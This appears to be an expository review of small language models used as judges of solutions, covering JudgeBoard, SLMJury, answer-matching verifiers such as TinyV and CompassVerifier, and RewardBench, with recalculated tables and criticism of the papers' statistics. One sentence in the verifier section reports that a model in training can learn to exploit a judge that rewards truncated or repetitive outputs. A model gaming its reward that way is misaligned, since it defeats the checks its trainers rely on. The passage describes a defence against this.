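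MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is relatively strong on knowledge. It scores −2 on AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers, ahead of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 at −6. It is also slow to finish because it averages 84,000 output tokens per index task. One such task would take 20 minutes at 70 tokens a second, the speed the much smaller LFM2.5-1.2B reached on a phone.

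## JudgeBoard: judging solutions without the correct answer

A small model can solve most of the problems in a test and still fail to recognise wrong solutions to them, as Qwen2.5-3B did with problems like those in GSM8K. *JudgeBoard*, which Bi and colleagues presented at AAAI 2026, tests how well many more models judge solutions, and in more subjects. The smallest models it tested accepted almost every solution in competition mathematics, but they judged grade-school arithmetic much better.

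### How the test works

GPT-3.5 wrote the solutions for easier datasets such as GSM8K, and GPT-4o-mini wrote those for harder ones such as MATH. Bi and colleagues used each dataset's answer key to sort the solutions into right and wrong. For GSM8K, GSM-Plus and MATH, they aimed for equal numbers of each. A judge received the problem and one solution with its explanation, but not the answer key, and had to end its evaluation with "correct" or "wrong".

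The paper reports three accuracies. Overall accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. "Student wrong" accuracy, or the wrong-answer detection rate, is the share of incorrect solutions that the judge rejects. "Student right" accuracy is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts.

JudgeBoard also gives each judge an Elo rating, a system best known from chess. Two judges compete on the same solution, and one wins if its verdict is right and the other's is wrong. Otherwise they draw. If their ratings are $R_i$ and $R_j$, judge $i$'s expected score and new rating are

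$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}, \qquad R_i' = R_i + 10\,(S_i - E_i)$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. A win against an equally rated judge is worth 5 points.

If every judge meets every other on every solution, Elo gives no extra credit for right verdicts on solutions that other judges got wrong, although Bi and colleagues argue that it does. When a judge changes a wrong verdict to a right one, a draw becomes a win against an opponent that was wrong, and a loss becomes a draw against one that was right. Either way the judge gains half a point, however difficult the problem. In the paper's algebra results, each additional right verdict goes with about two Elo points for most judges, so the rating mostly repeats the overall accuracy.

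Some ratings don't fit this pattern. Qwen3-8B gave 109 right verdicts in algebra, ten more than Mistral-7B, but has a slightly lower rating (976 against 978). On the algebra problems in OmniMATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, Llama-3.2-3B was right 28% of the time and Gemma 3 27B was right 66%, yet the Llama model has the higher rating. The order, choice or scoring of the matches must be responsible, so the accuracies are a safer guide than the ratings.

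### The algebra results

The paper's appendix lists 93 right and 93 wrong solutions for MATH algebra, but the published percentages convert to whole numbers of solutions only if there were 97 right and 93 wrong. The counts and the last column below are calculations from the published table.

| Judge | Right solutions accepted (of 97) | Wrong solutions caught (of 93) | Overall accuracy | Share right among accepted |
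|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 97 | 0 | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 97 | 2 | 52.1% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | 3 | 51.6% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96 | 14 | 57.9% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 26 | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97 | 12 | 57.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 95 | 20 | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95 | 53 | 77.9% | 70.4% |

Qwen3-0.6B accepted all 97 correct solutions, which is a bad sign. A model with 0.6 billion parameters would almost certainly have gotten some of these problems wrong, so if it had compared the solutions with its own answers, it would have rejected some correct ones. It apparently agreed with what it read instead of checking it against its own answers.

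Qwen3-1.7B did a little better. A solution it accepted had a 55% chance of being right, compared with 51% for a solution picked at random, so its approval was very weak evidence of correctness. Its rejections were rare but reliable: 14 of the 15 solutions it rejected were wrong. Someone could use it to discard a few bad solutions with little compute, but not to certify good ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, rejected 53 of the 93 wrong solutions, but three in ten of the solutions it accepted were still wrong.

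A judge like this also makes a poor grader. Qwen3-1.7B accepted 175 of the 190 solutions, so anyone who used it to grade GPT-4o-mini would report a score of 92% when the true score was 51%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a correction for such errors. If $q_1$ is the share of right solutions a judge accepts and $q_0$ is its detection rate, then for a true score $\theta$ the expected reported score is

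$$\hat p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The correction needs a sample graded by people to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$. It also works badly for a judge that accepts nearly everything, because the denominator is close to zero. For Qwen3-1.7B on algebra, the denominator is 0.14, so a one-point error in the reported score becomes a seven-point error in the corrected score. For Qwen3-0.6B, the same one-point error becomes about 46 points.

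The results are similar for the other two MATH subjects in the main table, number theory and counting & probability. Across all three subjects, Qwen3-0.6B caught 14 of 243 wrong solutions, Llama-3.2-3B caught 11, Qwen3-1.7B caught 35 and Qwen3-30B-A3B caught 174.

Most judges caught a smaller share of wrong solutions in algebra than in the other subjects. Bi and colleagues take this as a sign that language models are bad at manipulating symbols. Labeling errors could also be a reason, because an algebraic answer can take several equivalent forms and an automatic comparison may mark a correct one as wrong. A judge that rightly accepted that answer would then be scored as having missed an error. The paper describes no human check of the labels.

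### Easier and harder problems

The next table gives wrong-answer detection rates on all six datasets. The figures for MATH, OmniMATH and GPQA are averages across subjects, weighted by the number of wrong solutions in each.

| Judge | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | ARC-Challenge | MATH | OmniMATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 68 | 44 | 28 | 243 | 565 | 207 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 46% | 20% | 14% | 6% | 33% | 8% |
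| Qwen3-1.7B | 71% | 32% | 32% | 14% | 40% | 7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37% | 7% | 36% | 5% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 27% | 32% | 43% | 58% | 11% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 87% | 25% | 21% | 30% | 25% | 0.5% |

GSM8K is the one dataset where a small judge did well. Qwen3-1.7B caught 71% of the wrong solutions, and its overall accuracy of 83% implies that it accepted about 96% of the right ones. Its approval was informative: about 76% of the solutions it accepted were right, compared with 50% of all the solutions. It may have done well because the problems are easy, or because the solver was weaker than the one used for MATH. Zhou and colleagues found that weak solvers' mistakes are easier to spot. JudgeBoard's results can't separate these two explanations.

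On GSM-Plus, the altered version of GSM8K, no judge of any size caught more than 39% of the 44 wrong solutions. A large part of those solutions may be to problems that leave out a necessary fact, since GPT-3.5 probably failed most of these problems. A judge that also overlooked the missing fact would accept the answer.

A judge can score high accuracy on ARC-Challenge while judging poorly. The appendix gives 28 wrong and 68 right solutions, but the reported accuracies only make sense if about 82% of the solutions were right, which is also the score a judge would get by accepting everything. Qwen3-0.6B scored 79%, Qwen3-1.7B 81% and Llama-3.2-3B 65%, so none of the small judges reached that baseline. Llama-3.2-3B caught ten of the 28 wrong solutions, more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but it rejected 27% of the right ones.

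On OmniMATH, most of GPT-4o-mini's solutions were wrong, so rejecting every solution would give an accuracy of 74% in algebra. Only one combination of judge and prompt scored higher, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with 76%. Qwen3-1.7B caught a larger share of errors than it did on MATH, but it also rejected more right solutions, about a fifth of those it judged in algebra. It was only slightly better than on MATH at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In discrete mathematics, it accepted 60% of the right solutions and 72% of the wrong ones.

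The Qwen3 figures for OmniMATH are also somewhat unreliable. One version of Qwen3-4B has an overall accuracy of 56% in algebra, but 57% on the wrong solutions and 65% on the right ones. The overall accuracy should fall between the other two, so the judge probably gave no usable verdict on some solutions, and the three accuracies treat those cases differently.

Nearly every judge did poorly on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama caught one wrong solution out of 207. The best two judges, Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, caught 40 each. Larger judges had no clear advantage on these questions, because all the judges accepted most of the solutions.

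Other studies have found the same tendency to accept. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls it agreeableness bias. In its test on feedback about 366 incorrect programs by high-school students, even leading models recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The bias is common among judges, but training can evidently reverse it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judges used in reinforcement learning, reports that AceMath-7B-RM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to score mathematics solutions, accepted only 2% of incorrect responses on one set but rejected 39% of correct ones.

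### Does a better solver make a better judge?

Bi and colleagues plotted each judge's accuracy on MATH against its score as a solver and found that the two rise together. They also report that the Qwen3 models and Llama 4 judge better than they solve. That comparison is misleading because a judge can score about 51% by accepting every solution, while a solver has no equivalent shortcut. The solving scores also come from the developers' technical reports, which may have used different prompts or settings from those given to the judges.

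The two clearest exceptions are Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B, which were very good judges but only average solvers according to those reports. Zhou and colleagues measured solving and judging under their own conditions, which makes their evidence stronger. They found a close link between the two skills on problems of medium difficulty, but it did not hold for the hardest or easiest ones. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, however good the judge was at solving. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost everything yet differed by about 10 points as judges, so a model that can solve a problem may still miss a subtle mistake in someone else's solution.

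Who wrote the solution also matters. Lu and colleagues found that better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions written by themselves or by models from the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. JudgeBoard's setup favours the judges, because OpenAI's models wrote the solutions and models from other developers judged them. A small model that checks its own work may do even worse than these results suggest.

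Long reasoning greatly improves solving, but it had no consistent effect on judging in JudgeBoard. With Qwen3's reasoning mode on, the number of wrong MATH solutions caught, out of 243, fell from 104 to 94 for the 4-billion-parameter model, rose from 58 to 74 for the 8-billion model and fell from 99 to 94 for the 14-billion model. Bi and colleagues didn't test the two smaller Qwen3 models in this mode. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B caught more errors on easier problems when they reasoned at length, but both still missed many errors by strong solvers.

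With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B caught barely half as many wrong solutions on MATH as the 4-billion version, although it was the best of all the judges on GSM-Plus. The gap of 46 solutions on MATH is probably too large to be due to chance, and the paper doesn't explain it. A fault in Qwen3-8B's MATH run would explain the gap and part of the apparent benefit of reasoning mode.

Chance is a serious concern for the smaller datasets. Qwen3-1.7B's 14 of 93 in algebra is compatible with a true detection rate of 9% to 24%, and its 9 of 28 on ARC-Challenge with a rate of 18% to 51%. The right and wrong solutions also mostly belong to different problems. Wrong solutions tend to come from harder problems, so a judge could gain some accuracy by marking solutions wrong more often when the problem looks difficult.

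### Can better prompts fix small judges?

All the judges received the same basic instructions. Bi and colleagues also tried adding one of three profiles, which told the judge to be a "logical thinker", a "robust reasoner" or a "deductive reasoner". The profiles made little difference to the small judges on OmniMATH. The deductive profile raised Qwen3-1.7B's detection rate from 40% to 44% and left Llama-3.2-3B's at 8%. All three profiles encourage careful reasoning in general terms, so they test only a narrow part of what prompting can do. Zhou and colleagues tried two quite different prompts with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, one of which made it solve the problem before judging. Errors by stronger solvers were still harder for it to catch with both prompts.

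In their survey of earlier work, Bi and colleagues write that Bansal and others found small models can judge reasoning effectively with appropriate prompting, but the paper they cite did not find this. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) studied how much of a single model, the 66-billion-parameter OPT-66B, is necessary for in-context learning, the ability to perform a task from instructions or examples in the prompt.

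Bansal and colleagues removed parts of OPT-66B and measured its accuracy on 14 language tasks, mostly common-sense and reading questions. Removing 70% of the attention heads and 20% of the feed-forward networks together left about 42 billion parameters and lowered average accuracy by only 5 points when the prompt contained no examples. None of the tasks required the model to assess a line of reasoning. The closest is MultiRC, where a model marks candidate answers to questions about a passage as true or false, and OPT-66B did poorly on it even before any removal. Bi and colleagues date the paper to 2024, so they may have meant a different one. As it stands, the citation does not support the claim about small judges.

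Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose reading a small model's judgement from its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, instead of from the text it writes. They report that these states contain useful information about the quality of an answer even when the model generates text poorly. If this works for mathematics solutions, some of the failures in JudgeBoard may occur because models have this information but don't turn it into a correct verdict. A better prompt alone would not be enough to fix this, because someone would have to train a separate program to read the hidden states.

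### Judges that debate

Bi and colleagues propose multi-agent judging as a remedy. Several copies of one model, each with a different profile, judge a solution independently and explain their verdicts. They then read and criticise one another's evaluations, defend or revise their own, and decide by majority vote. The next table shows overall accuracy across the 500 MATH solutions in the three subjects, calculated from the published percentages.

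| Model (billions of parameters) | Alone | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4) | 70.4% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3 (8) | 62.2% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3 (14) | 69.0% | 86.6% |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 71.0% | 71.8% |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 73.6% | 71.2% |
| Phi-4 (14) | 69.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (30) | 85.2% | |

In algebra, debate raised Qwen3-4B's judging accuracy from 64% to 76%. The model caught 49 of the 93 wrong solutions instead of 26, and still accepted 96 of the 97 right ones. A gain that large without more false rejections is impressive. But debate helped only the Qwen3 models, and Gemma 3 and Phi-4 gained nothing overall. Bi and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-14B with debate beat Qwen3-30B-A3B without it, but the difference is seven verdicts out of 500, which could easily be chance.

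Voting alone can't explain the gain. If three judges each catch 28% of wrong solutions independently, a majority of them will catch only about 19%, because two must notice the same error. Copies of one model aren't independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates that, on another test, votes within juries made up of one Qwen3 model have correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, and concludes that majority voting is not a general way to make judges more reliable. *Beyond Consensus* finds that letting a minority of judges veto an answer reduces agreeableness bias more than majority voting does, although the judges' poor detection rates still limit the result.

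The improvement must therefore arise before the vote, presumably when one judge spots an error and its argument changes the others' verdicts. It might also come from the extra text the judges write. The paper doesn't compare debate with a single judge given the same amount of computation, or with a vote without debate. Debate can also do harm. In number theory, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 caught 36 of the 63 wrong solutions alone but only 26 after debate.

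The main table on debate includes no model with fewer than 4 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether debate works for small judges. They would start from a much worse position. Even if three copies of Qwen3-1.7B judged independently, at least one would notice an algebra error only about 39% of the time. Otherwise, all three would begin by agreeing that the wrong solution was right.

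## SLMJury: judging solutions with the correct answer in hand

JudgeBoard's small judges approved almost every solution to a MATH problem, right or wrong. They didn't have the correct answer, but someone who grades a benchmark usually does. In June 2026, Laddha and colleagues published SLMJury, which tested 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and gave each one the correct answer. Small models did far better with it. Qwen3-1.7B reached 86% accuracy, against 89.6% for the best judge, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. But a judge that accepted every solution would have scored 68%, and the smallest models either scored below that or needed long reasoning to beat it.

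### Two solvers, eight datasets and two length limits

Two solvers, a compressed 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, each answered 32,412 problems, so each judge assessed 64,824 solutions per setting. The problems come from three mathematics datasets (GSM8K, GSM-Plus and MATH), two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) and three other multiple-choice tests (HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions). Qwen2.5 got 95% of GSM8K right, and Llama-3.1-8B got 82%. A program labeled each solution right or wrong by extracting its final answer and comparing it with the answer key.

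The judge received the problem, the reference and the solution. For mathematics, the reference could include the dataset's own worked solution. In one setting the judge had 10 tokens, enough for the single word "Correct" or "Incorrect". In the other it had up to 8,192 tokens to reason before its verdict, and the Qwen3 models ran in reasoning mode. Three of the 16 judges always reason at length, so they ran only in the second setting. A verdict that the program couldn't parse counted as an error.

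The overall accuracies weight each dataset by its size, although one caption calls them plain averages. GSM-Plus and HellaSwag make up 64% of the problems, so they largely determine the ranking.

### Mostly a matching task

The judge mostly compares a solution's final answer with the reference answer, and both prompts instruct it to ignore the reasoning. A solution that reaches the right answer through a mistake counts as correct, so rejecting it would lower the judge's accuracy. SLMJury therefore doesn't test whether a judge can tell sound reasoning from unsound. The judge still has to find the final answer in a long solution and recognise that, for example, $(x+1)^2$ and $x^2+2x+1$ are equivalent.

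The results on MATH suggest that a reference answer helps a small judge catch many more wrong solutions. Laddha and colleagues don't report how many wrong solutions the small judges caught, but we can calculate a minimum from the judges' accuracies. About 37% of the MATH solutions were wrong, and Qwen3-1.7B misjudged fewer than 10% of all solutions when it reasoned first. Even if every error was a wrong solution that it accepted, it caught more than 70% of the wrong ones. By the same calculation, it caught more than half when it gave one-word verdicts. In the test by Bi and colleagues, which provided no reference, it caught 14%. The two tests used different solvers and selected problems differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

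The small judges did much worse when there was no answer to match. Laddha and colleagues also had the judges rate 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with human experts' ratings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.52 for Phi-4, 0.22 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.08 for Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen3-1.7B is less than 4 points behind Phi-4 at matching answers, but its correlation with the experts is less than half of Phi-4's.

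### Which small judges beat accepting everything

The accept-all baseline is high because the solvers were strong. On GSM8K, for instance, the two solvers got 95.5% and 82.5% right, so accepting every solution would be correct 89.0% of the time. The last two columns count the datasets on which a judge beat this baseline.

| Judge | Accuracy, 10 tokens | Accuracy, 8,192 tokens | Datasets above baseline, 10 tokens | Datasets above baseline, 8,192 tokens |
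|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 68.4% | 68.4% | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 65.5% | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.9% | 79.9% | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.1% | 86.0% | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.7% | 76.9% | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.8% | 81.8% | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 89.6% | 87.2% | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

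The next table gives the accuracies of the four smallest judges on each dataset, in percent, first with 10 tokens and then with 8,192.

| Dataset | Accepts everything | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.0 | 31.5, 74.9 | 89.2, 95.1 | 73.6, 90.1 | 95.8, 96.4 |
| GSM-Plus | 69.7 | 39.6, 67.5 | 72.1, 84.0 | 76.9, 88.5 | 88.5, 88.9 |
| MATH | 63.4 | 42.8, 58.6 | 65.5, 81.1 | 84.4, 89.1 | 83.7, 90.3 |
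| ARC-Easy | 85.1 | 48.0, 80.5 | 85.1, 80.5 | 78.4, 85.5 | 87.3, 87.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.7 | 45.9, 77.7 | 80.5, 76.2 | 72.1, 81.6 | 86.7, 87.2 |
| HellaSwag | 61.4 | 46.2, 60.6 | 56.5, 62.7 | 67.3, 64.8 | 77.2, 78.4 |
| WinoGrande | 73.0 | 48.6, 70.5 | 72.8, 80.4 | 63.5, 78.3 | 85.9, 90.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 60.2 | 46.7, 58.9 | 58.6, 68.9 | 55.6, 63.0 | 79.6, 82.8 |

Llama-3.2-1B never beats the baseline. Its one-word verdicts are worse than coin flips, and worst on GSM8K, where nearly nine in ten solutions are correct. A judge that rejected most solutions regardless of their content would show the same pattern.

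Qwen3-0.6B seems to have the opposite bias. With one-word verdicts, it scores within 0.3 points of the baseline on GSM8K, both ARC datasets and WinoGrande, so it probably accepted nearly every solution there, as it did in JudgeBoard. Its small lead on MATH may not be real, because the baseline rises to about 66% if Laddha and colleagues left out the solutions whose answers their program couldn't extract, as one of their appendices states. Reasoning raises this judge's scores in mathematics by 6 to 16 points.

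Qwen3-1.7B is the smallest judge that beats the baseline on every dataset in both settings. It also beats both 3-billion-parameter judges overall, so the model family matters as well as size. Qwen2.5-3B is especially uneven across datasets. Its one-word verdicts are 96% accurate on GSM-Plus but only 56% on HellaSwag, where accepting every solution would have scored 61%.

### A ceiling that the judges share

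Even the best judges score only about 80% on HellaSwag. With reasoning, seven judges from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters score between 78.4% and 79.7% on it, compared with 87.3% to 88.0% on ARC-Easy. Laddha and colleagues attribute the HellaSwag result to the common sense its questions require. But the judge already has the letter of the correct option and only needs to see which option the solution chose.

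A likelier explanation is that some labels are wrong. The labelling program had to find the chosen letter in free-form text. When it found no clear statement of the answer, it used looser rules, such as taking the last letter from A to D. If it misread a solution, every competent judge would disagree with its label. HellaSwag accounts for 31% of Phi-4's verdicts but 61% of its errors. Without HellaSwag, Phi-4's one-word verdicts are 94% accurate and Qwen3-1.7B's reasoned verdicts are 89% accurate. Both judges are probably better than their overall scores, and the gap between them is probably a little wider.

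### Quick verdicts or reasoning

The main finding of SLMJury is that one-word verdicts work better for mathematics, while reasoning works better for general questions. In mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges tested in both settings did better with one-word verdicts. Laddha and colleagues infer that the better setting depends on the type of task rather than the judge's capability.

The per-dataset results also point to capability. All seven judges with more than three billion parameters did better in mathematics with quick verdicts, but only one of the six small judges, Qwen2.5-3B, did. The four smallest did better with reasoning on all three mathematics datasets. Qwen3-1.7B gained less than a point from reasoning on GSM8K and GSM-Plus, but almost 7 points on MATH, where equivalent answers take more varied forms. Perhaps a larger model can recognise two equivalent expressions immediately, while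 a small one has to work through the comparison.

On average across all the datasets, every judge with 1.7 billion parameters or fewer also did better with reasoning, by 2 to 22 points. Qwen2.5-3B lost about a point overall, because a drop of more than 10 points on GSM-Plus and MATH outweighed its gains elsewhere. Outside mathematics, reasoning made the smallest judges worse in a few cases. Qwen3-0.6B lost more than 4 points on each ARC dataset, perhaps partly because nearly 5% of the verdicts it gave with reasoning were unreadable. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues also favour reasoning when small Qwen3 models choose the better of two answers (*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, 2025).

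Reasoned verdicts cost more than quick ones, though probably not by the factor of nearly 800 that Laddha and colleagues calculate. Their figure assumes that every reasoned verdict uses all 8,192 tokens and that reading the prompt costs almost nothing. If the prompt has 500 tokens and each costs a quarter as much as an output token, a quick verdict costs the same as 135 output tokens and the longest reasoned one the same as 8,317, about 62 times as much. Shorter reasoning would narrow the gap further. For a judge like Qwen3-1.7B, which gains less than 2 points overall from reasoning, quick verdicts may still be better value.

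### Voting and debate

Laddha and colleagues formed all ten possible three-member juries from their five best judges and took the majority verdict. The juries scored between 88.8% and 89.6%, and the best of them beat Phi-4 alone by only 0.06 points. If three judges each err with probability $\varepsilon$ and their errors are independent, the majority errs with probability

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^3$$

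With $\varepsilon = 0.105$, roughly Phi-4's error rate, this is 3.1%, so independent judges would have reached about 97%. These judges evidently make most of their errors on the same solutions. Wrong labels would produce this result, since voting can't correct them. All five judges have at least 8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't test voting among smaller ones, whose errors may overlap less.

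The debates did include small judges. As in JudgeBoard, the judges gave separate verdicts, criticised one another's arguments and revised their own. Each debate had three judges and ended when they all agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, the majority decided. Some debates used three copies of one model with different amounts of randomness, and others used three different models.

| Judges in the debate | Accuracy after debate | Best member alone, with reasoning |
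|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Llama-3.2-1B | 63.0% | 65.5% |
| Three copies of Qwen3-0.6B | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.0% | 79.9% |
| Three copies of Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) | 86.9% | 87.6% |
| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B | 83.9% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B | 84.5% | 87.8% |

Every debating team did worse than its best member did alone. The two mixed teams beat the average of their members, so debate can still be useful to someone who doesn't know which judge is best. In the debates between copies of Qwen3-4B, 35–40% of the initial disagreements ended with a copy that had started out right accepting a wrong argument.

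In JudgeBoard, by contrast, debate raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH by 12 points. SLMJury gives judges the correct answer and JudgeBoard does not, which probably explains much of the difference. When judges don't have the answer, one may find an error that the others missed, and the others can then check it. A judge that has the answer mostly needs to decide whether two answers match, so further discussion mainly risks changing a correct verdict to a wrong one. Qwen3-4B also had much less room to improve in SLMJury, and the debate rules differed. No experiment has changed only whether judges see the correct answer, so this explanation remains untested.

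### Strict and lenient instructions

Laddha and colleagues also tested five judges under six added instructions, which they call adversarial personas, though most resemble ordinary grading advice. The lenient instruction is to give partial credit and tolerate minor errors, while the strict one describes a highly critical academic reviewer. The smallest of the five judges, Phi-4-mini, has 3.8 billion parameters, so none of them counts as small.

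The larger judges were fairly steady across instructions. Qwen3-14B's one-word verdicts stayed within 0.2 points of its usual accuracy under all six. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 87% to 77% under the lenient instruction because it began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. The accuracy of Phi-4-mini's reasoned verdicts fell from 88% to 76% under the strict instruction, though that of its one-word verdicts fell by little more than a point. Long reasoning made three of the five judges more sensitive to the instructions and two less sensitive. A model with one or two billion parameters may be no steadier than Phi-4-mini.

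The experiment also gives a reason to distrust leads of a point or two in the main ranking, which may depend more on the prompt than on the judge's ability. Every added instruction improved Qwen3-4B's one-word verdicts, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. With the lenient instruction it scored 89.7%, slightly above Phi-4 with the standard prompt.

### Small models trained only to match answers

None of the judges in SLMJury had special training for the task. Developers have trained other small models only to check whether an answer matches the reference, partly for use in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The usual checker there is a program that applies fixed rules, and it often rejects a correct answer written in an unexpected way. For example, if the reference is the interval $(-\infty, -5)$ and the model writes $k < -5$, the model may get no reward.

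In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model attempt problems from a large mathematics collection, and gathered 226,000 answers that a widely used program, Prime Verifier, had rejected. Two large language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct, and a manual check of 200 found one mistake. (This is the share of rejected answers, though the abstract describes it as 38% of all the model's responses.) The most common cause was ordinary language in either the reference answer or the model's answer. For a question about which of two clocks is right more often, for example, the reference answer was a full sentence and the model had written only "stopped".

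Missing correct answers is especially harmful on hard problems, where it can make every attempt in a GRPO group appear to fail. Early in one training run, Prime Verifier marked every attempt wrong for 50% of the problems, while a large language model did so for 35%.

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on 159,000 labelled examples. It takes the problem, the reference answer and the proposed answer as input, and outputs "True" or "False". The training program runs it only on answers that Prime Verifier has rejected, so it adds 6% to the training time. A version that reasoned before giving its verdict produced similar results, but training with it took 54 hours instead of 19.

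Adding TinyV raised the final score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 58.6% to 68.7% on problems the team chose because their answers are hard to check. The gain on MATH-500 was one point, and results on two other mathematics tests were mixed. A specialised mathematics version of the model showed a similar pattern. Better matching seems to help mainly with answers that rules handle badly. TinyV also risks rewarding wrong answers, because it can only turn rejections into acceptances and some of those acceptances may be mistaken.

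A model with half a billion parameters can be enough for routine matching. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 14 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on about 43,000 examples labelled by GPT-4o and, in part, by people. On new datasets, the smallest model was 95.5% accurate and a 3-billion version was 96.2% accurate, the same as GPT-4o. The best rule-based program reached 78%. In mathematics the smallest model was 92% accurate, but rejecting every answer would have scored at least 78%, because most of the answers were wrong.

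The models differ more on harder cases. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called VerifierBench, built from answers on which other models had disagreed, and trains matchers of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. A little over 60% of the answers in the test are wrong or unusable, so a judge could reach that accuracy by rejecting everything. The F1 score is more informative because it would be zero for such a judge. It combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

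| Judge (billions of parameters) | Accuracy | F1 | F1 in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, no special training (7) | 57.9% | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| xVerify (0.5) | 79.8% | 70.0% | 42.6% |
| xVerify (8) | 80.8% | 70.4% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1 (undisclosed) | 81.1% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| CompassVerifier (3) | 85.0% | 80.4% | 71.0% |
| CompassVerifier (32) | 90.8% | 87.7% | 80.8% |

The half-billion-parameter xVerify model performs almost as well as the 8-billion one and about as well as GPT-4.1, so training matters much more than size here. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the untrained Qwen2.5, because Liu and colleagues removed the easy cases, which were the answers on which three Qwen2.5 models agreed. CompassVerifier has an advantage because it was trained on data from the same source as the test. But it also leads on the hard part of another team's benchmark, where its 3-billion version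 is 87% accurate and the half-billion xVerify is 78% accurate.

Some of the hard cases require more than recognising equal quantities. For example, an equal but unsimplified answer is wrong if the problem asks for simplest form. Liu and colleagues collected more than 20 such patterns from human reviews and generated training examples for them. Rewards from CompassVerifier led to higher scores on AIME and MATH-500 than rewards from a rule-based program in reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Liu and colleagues also trained CompassVerifier to label truncated or endlessly repetitive outputs separately, because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge that rewards them.

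## RewardBench and FLIP: choosing the better of several answers

In JudgeBoard, small judges graded one solution at a time and accepted most of the wrong ones. This leniency matters less when a judge has to choose between solutions, because a judge that would accept two solutions separately may still pick the right one when given both. When allowed to reason at length, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 picked the better answer 87% of the time in a test of mathematics and programming. But when small judges have four candidates and can write only a little, they often do worse than guessing.

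### The pairs in RewardBench

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of answers to test reward models, which are judges whose scores guide the training of other models. One answer in each pair is clearly better, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The benchmark has four main sections.

- Chat has 358 pairs of answers to ordinary requests, usually with a wide gap in quality.
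- Chat Hard has 456 pairs, many of them with a fluent answer that misses what the user asked for.
- Safety has 740 pairs. In 490 of them the better answer is a refusal, and in the other 250 the request only sounds dangerous and the better answer is a helpful one.
- Reasoning has 1,431 pairs. In 447, a person's solution to a mathematics problem competes with a faulty one from a language model, and in 984, working code competes with a version that has a bug.

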